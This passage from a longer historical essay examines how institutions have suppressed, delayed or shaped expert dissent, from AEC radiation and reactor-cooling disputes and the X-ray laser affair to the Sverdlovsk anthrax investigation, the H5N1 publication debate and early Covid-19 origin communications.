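The commissioners considered making laboratory employees clear their public statements, but Seaborg and a colleague persuaded them not to. Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, nevertheless pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper that called for a halt to building reactors. Gofman and Tamplin later said that Batzel had left little of the paper except the prepositions and conjunctions. Walker calls this an exaggeration, since the paper Tamplin delivered was still forceful, but he also calls the censorship indefensible.

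By July 1970 Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. Gofman had lost two of twelve, but he did not consider this a reprisal because other offices had lost as many or more. The AEC blamed budget cuts, and Batzel said that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement. Walker concludes that the AEC or the laboratory was retaliating, because Tamplin's losses were disproportionate and his work became a low priority only after he began criticising nuclear power. Walker was the official historian of the AEC's successor agency, so institutional loyalty would have inclined him against this conclusion.

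Gofman's behaviour also gave his managers good reason to complain. He said that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official, and called a physicist who disagreed with him idiotic. Livermore's director told him to stop sending libellous letters or leave. His behaviour lost him support among scientists, but many members of the public found him more believable once he could say that his employer was persecuting him.

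Under pressure from the Senate, the government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the risks. Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* credits the dispute with prompting the review. In 1972 the Academy's committee estimated that 0.17 rads a year would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually, most likely about 6,000. In 2006 the Academy estimated that 100 millisieverts, roughly 10 rads of ordinary radiation, would give about one person in a hundred cancer. At 0.17 rads a year, a person accumulates about 12 rads in 70 years. In a population of 200 million, that would mean roughly 34,000 cases a year, close to the 32,000 to which Gofman and Tamplin later raised their estimate. The Academy also assumed that harm is proportional to dose, which some scientists still dispute. But Gofman and Tamplin's estimate of the risk per rad has held up well, although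 the exposure they assumed never happened.

In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets for power plants that would cut the permitted exposure to about a hundredth of its previous level. The head of its regulatory staff denied that Gofman and Tamplin had influenced the proposal. Walker doubts that the AEC would have defied Congress and much of the industry without pressure from its critics.

### The emergency core cooling hearings

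If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, decay produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown. The emergency cooling system has to flood the core within a minute or two. Otherwise the metal tubes around the fuel get hot enough to react with steam. This reaction heats the tubes further and makes them brittle, so they may shatter when the cold water arrives. Steam from the hot core can also push the incoming water back.

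Nobody had tested emergency cooling in a full-sized reactor, so the AEC relied on computer calculations. In the winter of 1970 to 1971, its Idaho laboratory tested a small, electrically heated model, and most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The computer programs had not predicted this, although the AEC could fairly reply that the model was too unlike a real reactor to show what would happen in one. According to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the AEC issued interim criteria for cooling systems in June 1971, effective immediately, and justified them partly by the new tests.

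Government experts had already raised doubts in private. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission records, David Okrent, a member of the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety, complained in about 1970 that the regulatory staff had not arranged for the committee to receive a report questioning core cooling in both main types of American reactor. In June 1971 Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of that staff wrote in a memo that the calculations were too uncertain to justify licensing plants. In December William Cottrell, who directed safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote that he and his colleagues were not certain the interim criteria were cautious enough.

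Opponents of nuclear power were raising the subject at one licensing hearing after another. At the hearing on the Indian Point plant near New York, their lawyer asked for permission for Daniel Ford, an economist with the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), to question witnesses himself, to avoid "the whispering back and forth" (transcript kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission). The AEC decided to settle the matter for all plants at once and opened a national hearing in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) note that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which UCS provided the technical expertise.

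Ford and the coalition's lawyers could now ask government experts about their own memos. Rosen, Colmar and researchers from Oak Ridge repeated in public the doubts they had expressed in private. As witnesses they had to answer, and nobody could accuse them of going to the newspapers. The questioner had to be well informed, because a lawyer who didn't know which calculation to ask about could have accepted a vague answer. The safety committee, which normally advised only the AEC, also had to respond to the coalition, and in October 1972 its chairman swore to the truth of its written answers (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972).

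The hearing did not force the AEC to agree with its experts. In a 1973 lawsuit summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), opponents alleged that the AEC was still ignoring both the safety committee and the heads of its cooling research programme. In December 1973 the AEC adopted somewhat stricter rules, which lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations.

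In tests that began in 1978 in a small nuclear reactor in Idaho, emergency water reached the core, which stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. Critics who expected the cooling to fail were therefore probably too pessimistic. Rosen and Colmar's narrower claim, that the AEC did not yet have good enough evidence that the cooling would work, was correct in 1971.

### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

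By the 1980s Batzel was Livermore's director. Its scientists were studying weapons for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to stop ballistic missiles. One was a laser that would turn some of a nuclear explosion's energy into beams of X-rays. Roy Woodruff, an associate director, was responsible for the work on the laser. Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, promoted it in Washington.

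On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction. He called the agreement "qualitative", meaning less close, and said that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. Batzel told Woodruff he would prefer that the letter not be sent, and Woodruff complied. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller as a "technical optimist". This account comes from *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

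A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He said a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur was then mainly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted a reply calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred him not to send it, this time objecting that Woodruff was discussing budgets with an official outside normal channels. Batzel suggested a meeting instead, and Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours but left nothing in writing. Teller had also written to Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. Woodruff assumed Batzel would not want him to answer that letter either, so he didn't draft a reply.

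Batzel therefore did not prevent Woodruff from speaking, but anyone who later read Nitze's files would have found only Teller's opinion. A letter also reaches people who were not at the meeting, and its author cannot easily deny its contents.

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. In a 1987 grievance to the university, he said that Batzel had downgraded him to the entry-level position of "analyst" and barred him from assignments that would give him visibility. A group of scientists who mostly opposed the missile defence plan gave the grievance to the press. They also released a memo in which a university official suggested making Woodruff's complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), a spokesman said Batzel's position was that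 Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist, but that only the director could speak for the laboratory. The spokesman did not know whether Teller had been speaking for it. The science journalist Deborah Blum wrote in Physics and Society (1989) that Woodruff had regained a senior post, but that the university had refused all his requests to investigate whether the laboratory was describing the programme honestly.

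The GAO found that Livermore's official statements, including Woodruff's own, resembled most of those he had criticised. In January 1984, two weeks after drafting his correction, he had told Keyworth and others that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The scientists the GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. The GAO compared the disputed statements with the official ones but did not check whether the official ones were true, so it could show that Woodruff's programme had also been optimistic, but not that the optimism was justified. The GAO did not examine Woodruff's complaint of retaliation.

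The GAO's evidence also suggests that Woodruff was franker in his drafts than in what he sent to Washington. In a draft letter he circulated inside the laboratory in early 1985, he wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". In the version for the Energy Department, which now funded the weapons laboratories, he said more mildly that the physics might prove difficult. Batzel's objections may have made him cautious, but Woodruff also had to win money for the laser, so he had reason to sound hopeful anyway.

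Two investigators for the Energy Department defended Batzel's decisions. One was John Foster, a former director of Livermore and the Pentagon official who had let Garwin and Bethe publish in 1968. He reported that the officials who received Teller's claims did not feel misled. This is weak evidence, since saying otherwise would have meant admitting that they had been fooled. The other, George Dacey, thought Batzel had been entitled to keep Woodruff's objections out of writing, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with them.

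Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, an essay hostile to the university, says that five of the eight scientists interviewed for the audit felt the GAO had misrepresented them, and that Livermore later hired one of the auditors. The GAO refused to retract its report. Its reply, quoted in The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, was that some scientists might since have changed their opinions, but that it had "accurately reported what we were told at the time".

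In July 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and said scientists should fight out such disagreements "inside the lab". He added, "I put my money on Dr. Teller" (Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). Woodruff, who then led the laboratory's work on verifying arms treaties, said he had noticed subtle attempts to keep information from him. He left for Los Alamos in 1990. Livermore never produced a usable X-ray laser, and in 1992 the United States stopped the underground tests that the work required.

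José Fulco, a University of California physicist, complained in Physics and Society that he knew of only a handful of strong dissenters among the weapons laboratories' more than two thousand technical staff. He thought people in such a closed society had to adapt to its norms or leave. Seaborg, writing in the same issue, gave the university more credit and doubted that military or industrial managers would have let the laboratories' scientists speak so frankly. Neither could tell how many of the remaining staff sincerely supported the programme, as people who chose to design weapons might.

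### Nuclear winter at NASA

Managers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California delayed a study without disputing its conclusions. Three Ames scientists, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, did the study with Richard Turco, who worked for a private company, and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes how they built on earlier research into smoke from fires after a nuclear war and calculated how much the loss of sunlight would cool the earth. They planned to present the results at a conference in December 1982, but the director of Ames had them withdraw the paper. He was worried about the political reaction, and outside experts had not yet reviewed the work.

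Scientists reviewed the nuclear winter paper at a closed meeting in April 1983, and *Science* published it that December. The review was reasonable, because the calculation was simple and several later models gave less cooling. But Carl Sagan had already described the findings in a Sunday newspaper magazine in October, which he could do more safely as a Cornell professor than his co-authors at NASA could.

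### Whistleblower law and formal dissent

In 1978 Congress forbade nuclear plant owners and their contractors to punish employees for reporting safety violations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or testifying about them. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties when Congress abolished the AEC a few years earlier. A worker who was punished had 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which would investigate and could order the employer to give back the job and pay lost wages and damages.

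Courts disagreed about whether the law protected workers who had complained only to their own managers. In 1992 Congress confirmed that it did and extended the filing deadline to 180 days. Under the new rules, the worker must show that raising the concern contributed to the penalty, and the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Tamplin could have used such a rule to point out that he lost his staff soon after his speeches, and Livermore would have had to prove that he would have lost eleven people through budget cuts alone.

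The original law was written for civilian nuclear plants, and the 1992 changes extended it to many of the Energy Department's contractors. The department also had its own whistleblower rules, but in a later case Livermore argued that it could not be liable under them for reprisals before it agreed to comply in September 1994 (Department of Energy's *Motions to Dismiss*). This helps explain why Woodruff had to rely on the university's grievance procedure.

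Joe Gutierrez, who assessed the laboratory's own operations at Los Alamos, told members of Congress and a public interest group about neglected health and safety problems, which local newspapers then reported. In November 2002 a Labor Department board ordered the laboratory to pay his legal fees and the salary increases it had denied him, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Whistleblower cannot be punished for revelations in news media* (2002). The dispute dated back to the 1990s, so he waited years for a remedy even though he won.

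In 1980, the NRC also created a procedure for its own staff to dissent. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established position on a technical, legal or policy matter can file a "differing professional opinion". Experts who did not make the original decision review the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal. Managers are not allowed to retaliate. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, staff can object to a draft document through a separate procedure called non-concurrence, and can file a differing professional opinion later if the response does not satisfy them.

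Few employees use the formal dissent process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) counted 28 formal opinions in the decade from 2004, of which it had decided 24. It was encouraged that only 15% of employees said in a survey that they would be unwilling to file one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* gives 15% as the share who would be willing, probably a misreading of the same survey. It also reports that 13% of staff in 2015 felt unable to disclose a suspected violation of the law for fear of reprisal.

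People who file dissents are more worried than these surveys of the whole staff suggest. The NRC's inspector general found in 2000 that cases could take years, and that employees strongly believed filing a dissent would harm their careers (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*). In 2014 Senator Edward Markey said that a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had told his staff of systematic retaliation. An NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of an NRC division had filed a formal objection himself (Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 2014). According to Utility Dive, a leaked internal study found that every dissenter who answered a 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion.

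Answering was voluntary, and there are only a few dissenters a year, so angry people may have been more likely to reply. Someone who has lost an argument may also blame retaliation for missing a promotion they would not have received anyway. But colleagues who hear these stories may keep quiet whether or not the stories are accurate. Nearly forty years after the procedure began, Nuclear Regulatory Commission managers were still considering how employees should report retaliation for raising safety concerns, according to a 2019 agency plan.

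### Reporting to someone who cannot punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses. The FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*.

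A pilot or controller who makes a mistake can send NASA an account of it. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and alert the FAA and the industry. The FAA pays for the system, but its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* forbids it to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it normally waives the penalty, provided the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years (NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*). The pilot therefore gains something by reporting, whereas an NRC employee who files a dissent gets only a promise that nobody will retaliate.

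NASA runs a similar system for railways and now receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The large number makes it easier to hide who sent each one. Removing Woodruff's name from a report about the X-ray laser would not have hidden him from Batzel, because so few people knew enough to write it. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes or confusing procedures, which threatens an employer less than a claim that its main project does not work.

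The number of reports is not a reliable measure of danger. Nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report, so an increase in reports could mean that flying has become riskier or that more pilots trust NASA. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article on the system, cautions that people have often mistaken the reports for valid statistics.

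## Biosecurity experts and the control of evidence, 1979 to 2026

Tamplin and Woodruff had seen the data that their employers did not want them to discuss. Biosecurity experts often depend on others to get the evidence in the first place. A government can keep them away from an outbreak or refuse to share samples, and an agency can choose which specialists an advisory board hears. Experts may then be free to speak but reach the wrong conclusion because they lack evidence.

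### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, more than sixty people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city near the Urals that was closed to foreigners. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People usually catch it through the skin from infected animals, but inhaling the spores is far deadlier. The Soviet government said that the victims had eaten black-market meat from sick animals. American intelligence agencies suspected that Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city, had released spores into the air. If so, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons.

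Early in 1980 the CIA showed its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to renounce biological weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson explained why he thought the Soviet story about bad meat might be true. Textbooks said people fell ill five to seven days after exposure, but new cases had appeared in Sverdlovsk for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed in hours, while people could have kept eating bad meat from their refrigerators. He noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, but thought they might be on the same road. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how government analysts accounted for the six weeks. They theorized that a cloud killed the first victims and that meat from animals it had infected killed the later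 ones.

Meselson decided he had to go to Sverdlovsk. In 1983 a Soviet official seemed willing to invite him, then changed his mind after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* lists another refusal in May 1986. That summer Martin Kaplan, the head of Pugwash, passed on a new request, and the Soviet government invited Meselson to Moscow to meet four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak.

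In *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, Meselson (1986) recorded that Soviet officials told him there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths. They said that all the dead had intestinal anthrax and that the cause was a 29-ton batch of contaminated animal feed. They showed him 14 autopsy photographs and said that the lungs were undamaged. Next to their estimate that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat, he wrote "(how?)". The State Department complained that he had not asked enough "tough questions".

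In April 1988 Meselson brought three Soviet officials to the United States to present their account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak to more than 200 specialists. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He added that more documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". The next year he told a Senate committee that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Meselson now says that the article only reported what the Russians had told him, and that readers mistook it for his own belief. The article does label a long section as the Soviet doctors' account, but both quoted phrases are his own judgement.

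Meselson had a reason to be polite to Soviet officials. In September 1988, the month the article appeared, he wrote to the Soviet health minister to ask again for permission to visit. But he had found the meat story plausible in 1980, when he was advising the CIA and had no Soviet hosts to please. He also had good grounds for doubting American intelligence. The Reagan administration had accused Soviet allies of attacking villages in Southeast Asia with a poison called "yellow rain", and Meselson had helped show that the samples were bee droppings. According to *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* (Wade, 1994), he criticised the intelligence agencies while holding a top secret clearance, so fear of losing it does not seem to have restrained him. He probably made an honest mistake, using evidence that the Soviet government had selected.

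### The defectors and the map

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence questioned him for several years. Zilinskas (2006) recounts in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that no newspaper identified him until 1994, and that many people outside the security agencies learned only then that the Soviet Union had run the world's largest programme of this kind. Western secrecy protected Pasechnik and his information, but it also deprived independent scientists of some of the best evidence in their debate about Sverdlovsk.

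Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. He had been deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's supposedly civilian arm. In an interview for PBS's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said that staff at Compound 19 had removed a filter from an exhaust system and failed to replace it. The next shift started production, and spores escaped for perhaps an hour. He thought the government had lied because the truth would have revealed that it was violating the treaty.

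Alibek knew the programme well, but the Ministry of Defence ran Compound 19, so his account of the filter was probably second-hand. Zilinskas warns that Soviet ministries hid their work from one another and that nobody from the military side has ever spoken truthfully about it. Most of the programme's scientists could not have warned anyone, because their managers told them they were working on vaccines or defence. Russians who know more can still go to prison for revealing secrets from before 1992.

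Alibek also blamed the Western scientists who had doubted that the programme existed. He believed that strong American pressure in 1979 would have ended it by the mid-1980s. Nobody can check that, and Soviet leaders had resisted pressure on many other subjects. Still, a respected expert who is sincerely mistaken can be as useful to a government as one who stays silent out of fear.

Meselson finally reached the city, by then called Yekaterinburg, in June 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and President Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, had just said in an interview that the KGB had admitted a military cause. He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubts. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how Meselson's team found the details. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records,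 but local pathologists still had notes on 42 autopsies. A member of parliament supplied a government list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate their families. The team copied names from gravestones, and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives to find out where each victim had been in early April.

They could map 66 victims, including some who survived. Sixty had lived, worked or attended classes in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Five who lived and worked outside that area had attended classes for army reservists at a base beside the laboratory, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson had imagined in 1980 that this line was a road, but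 it was the path of the cloud.

The autopsies confirmed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Experiments published in the 1950s and 1960s had shown that spores could survive in monkeys' lungs for weeks before causing disease, which explained the long incubation period in Sverdlovsk, where one victim fell ill about six weeks after exposure. Meselson needed access to the city to prove where the anthrax came from, but he could have learned from the published experiments that the incubation period, his main objection to the cloud explanation, was a weak one.

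The team also estimated how much anthrax had escaped. About 2% of the workers in a pipe factory 2.8 kilometres downwind had fallen ill. If a dose of 8,000 spores kills half the people who inhale it, and susceptibility varies widely, a dose of nine spores is enough to kill 2%. With that dose, a model of how the cloud spread gave a release of about four billion spores, or a few milligrams. A different assumption about susceptibility gave 150 times as much, or nearly a gram.

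This mattered because the treaty allows defensive research, and an accident in such research could release a gram. American intelligence had estimated a release of as much as ten kilograms, which would imply weapons production. William Patrick, who had worked on American biological weapons for decades, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. The field study established the source of the outbreak, but not what Compound 19 had been making. Most of the evidence about what it made comes from the defectors, and no international inspector had visited the site when Alibek testified to Congress in May 1998. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, attached a newspaper interview from that March in which a Russian general still denied that the laboratory had caused the outbreak.

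### The bird flu papers

When the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered two unpublished bird flu studies in 2011, its members had the full manuscripts. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which organised their meetings and chose the speakers, had also paid for both studies.

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether that could change. They worked with ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Fouchier's team introduced mutations and then passed the virus from one ferret to the next until it spread through the air. Kawaoka's team achieved airborne spread with a hybrid of H5N1 and the milder H1N1 virus. The results could help health officials recognise a dangerous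 strain early, but could also help someone make one.

In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, Berns, Casadevall and other board members (2012) explained that they considered the possible harm of full publication greater than its benefit. None of them seems to have feared disappointing the agency that convened them.

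The two teams presented further data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had sponsored the research, then asked the board to reconsider, according to MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues*. The board met in private on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

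NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the second vote. The majority concluded that the mutated viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not give anyone an immediate weapon. They also feared that withholding the details would damage cooperation with countries where bird flu was circulating. The minority thought that Fouchier's viruses looked as dangerous as the original strain, and that existing surveillance was too poor for the mutation data to help much soon. By printing the minority's reasons, the board gave officials and the public a written record of the disagreement, the kind of record that Batzel had kept out of the X-ray laser files.

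Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH in a letter, leaked in April, that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce its result. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarised the letter in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own centre publishes. He wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's advice would affect them. He called the classified security briefing one of the most "useless" he had heard. He also disclosed that Fouchier had found another mutation, not included in the paper, that allowed airborne spread, so the board would soon face the same problem again.

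Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that the board had received a draft agenda on 21 March and that she could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that WHO and Department of Agriculture officials had represented the people who monitor bird flu, and that many members had found the security briefing helpful.

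Patterson's point about the agenda is good, since Osterholm could have objected before the meeting. Her answer about the conflict of interest, that the board members were themselves impartial experts, is less convincing because they still relied on flu researchers to tell them how hard the experiments were to copy. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute about the security briefing, because the briefing is classified. New data are enough to explain the board's reversal, but a funder that wanted its research published would have had little reason to organise the meeting differently.

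NIH kept Osterholm on the 23-member board after his letter leaked, but dismissed him and ten other members in July 2014. Begley and Morgan saw the email in which the board's executive director told the members that replacements had been approved, adding, "This may come as welcome news!" An NIH spokeswoman said that advisory committees routinely rotate members to bring in "fresh and diverse perspectives", and that the departing members' terms had been renewed several times.

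Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist and critic of risky virus research, told Lincoln Daily News that the real purpose of the dismissals was to end scrutiny of such experiments. The official reason, length of service, fits who was dismissed better than his explanation does. All eleven had served since the board began, according to The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*, so their length of service explains why they had to go, however they had voted. It does not explain why the board had been idle. CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* reported that NIH had not convened it since November 2012 and that members did not know why. An agency that no longer wants advice can stop calling meetings without dismissing anyone. JASON is harder to silence in this way because it chooses its own members and can look for another sponsor.

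NIH does not always give a reason for dismissing advisers. In March 2025 its acting director dismissed at least five advisers on mental health and drug abuse with a letter saying that members served "at the pleasure" of the director, according to The Transmitter's *Acting NIH director dismisses five neuroscientists from advisory boards* (2025).

### Praise for China, January 2020

The WHO needs a government's consent to enter its country or take samples there, much as outside evaluators of AI systems need the consent of AI companies. When a new coronavirus appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan, the WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the virus's genetic sequence quickly. On 30 January 2020 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that China was setting a new standard for responding to outbreaks.

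In June 2020 the Associated Press published excerpts from recordings of internal WHO meetings held that January. Maria Van Kerkhove, the WHO's technical lead on the virus, said that the staff were working with "very minimal information". Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said that Chinese officials were giving them news 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. Michael Ryan, the emergencies chief, wanted to press China harder and feared a repeat of 2002, when it had concealed the start of the SARS epidemic. The WHO was publicly praising China's handling of the outbreak at the time, so a change of mind cannot explain the difference between its private and public statements.

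The Associated Press also drew a defence from the recordings, which is that officials praised China to coax more information out of it. They worried about losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. The WHO said publicly that its staff had held frank conversations with governments at all levels, and the recordings show that many staff wanted to speak frankly.

Praising Chinese officials brought poor results in January. The most valuable information that month was the virus's genetic sequence, which several Chinese government laboratories had by the first week but did not publish. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released the sequence through an Australian colleague without official permission. The authorities temporarily closed his laboratory on 12 January, and the government laboratories published their sequences only after he had released his. China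 then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed information about patients.

The policy looks better in light of what happened in February. After Tedros visited Beijing at the end of January, China admitted an international team, whose report described almost 56,000 cases and gave other countries their first detailed picture of the disease. But in 2003 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of the WHO, publicly criticised China over SARS, and China soon disclosed many more cases and dismissed its health minister. A retired military surgeon had also exposed the hidden cases in Beijing that spring, so her criticism may not have been decisive. The episode does show that a government could still cooperate after the WHO publicly criticised it.

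Even if praise worked, it also made it harder for other countries to judge how far to trust China's figures. Their health ministers could not hear the recordings and had to rely on statements that were meant partly to please China. The WHO could have thanked China for what it had sent and listed what was still missing.

### The "Proximal Origin" messages

On 31 January 2020 Kristian Andersen, a biologist at Scripps Research, emailed Fauci about the new virus. He wrote that some of its features "(potentially) look engineered", and that he and three colleagues found its genome "inconsistent with expectations from evolutionary theory". He added that more analysis could change their opinions. The next day Jeremy Farrar, who led the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, held a conference call with Fauci, Andersen and other scientists, including Fouchier.

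That weekend Andersen told colleagues in a private message that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this kind of work. Andrew Rambaut, an evolutionary biologist in Edinburgh, warned of the "shit show" that would follow if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He proposed saying that they could not tell natural evolution from an escape without evidence of deliberate engineering, and that they were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen agreed that this was reasonable but said he hated it when politics entered science.

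On 17 March Andersen, Rambaut and three others published *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Newspapers and officials cited the paper for years to dismiss the idea of a leak. A Republican-led House committee obtained the messages and released many of them in 2023.

The authors say evidence changed their minds. At first they were suspicious of the part of the virus that attaches to human cells, because it fitted those cells so well. During February they learned that coronaviruses from pangolins, a scaly mammal that smugglers bring into China, had almost the same attachment region, which meant it could evolve naturally. Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told the House committee that they had considered a frightening hypothesis, tested it and rejected it, as scientists should.

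This answer is good on engineering but weaker on accidents, because a laboratory could collect a natural virus and let it escape, or change one by growing it in cells. On 20 February, Andersen himself told an editor at *Nature*, which had declined the paper, that the pangolin data did not help to "refute a lab origin", and that a laboratory origin was a serious scientific theory. In April, a month after publication, he told his co-authors that he was still not fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in a laboratory. His opinion had probably changed a lot since January, but the published sentence expressed more confidence than his private messages did.

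Critics suspect that money explains the gap. Later in 2020, Fauci's institute awarded Andersen's group a grant of about $8.9 million. But expert reviewers had scored the application in November 2019, before anyone had heard of the virus, and nobody in the published messages offers funding for a conclusion or threatens to withdraw it. The Democrats on the committee found no evidence that Fauci had dictated the paper. Still, he and Farrar had an unusual interest in it. Andersen told *Nature* that they had prompted the work, and Farrar suggested a late change of wording. The published paper didn't mention either man's role.

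Fear of political consequences is better documented. Rambaut gave it in his message as a reason for choosing one wording over another. Fouchier wrote after the call that further debate about the accusations would do "unnecessary harm to science in general and science in China in particular". He may have been right, but he also had a stake in the answer, since a laboratory accident would have brought new restrictions on work like his. The messages support a narrower charge than corruption, that some of the authors considered how China and the public would react when they decided how to describe an uncertain question. This would be a fault in the paper even if the virus came from an animal.

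### The search for an origin and the rules on research

In early 2021 a joint WHO-China team of international and Chinese scientists studied the origin of Covid-19 in Wuhan and reported that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely". That August the leader of the international group, Peter Ben Embarek, told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory, and had accepted one only if the report recommended no specific studies of the idea. This is the clearest case in the dispute of a government using access to shape a published risk assessment.

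Tedros was more candid when the report appeared in March 2021. He said that the team had struggled to obtain raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. In July the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan. His earlier fear that he would lose access if he criticized China was therefore realistic, although by then he had not obtained the data by being polite either.

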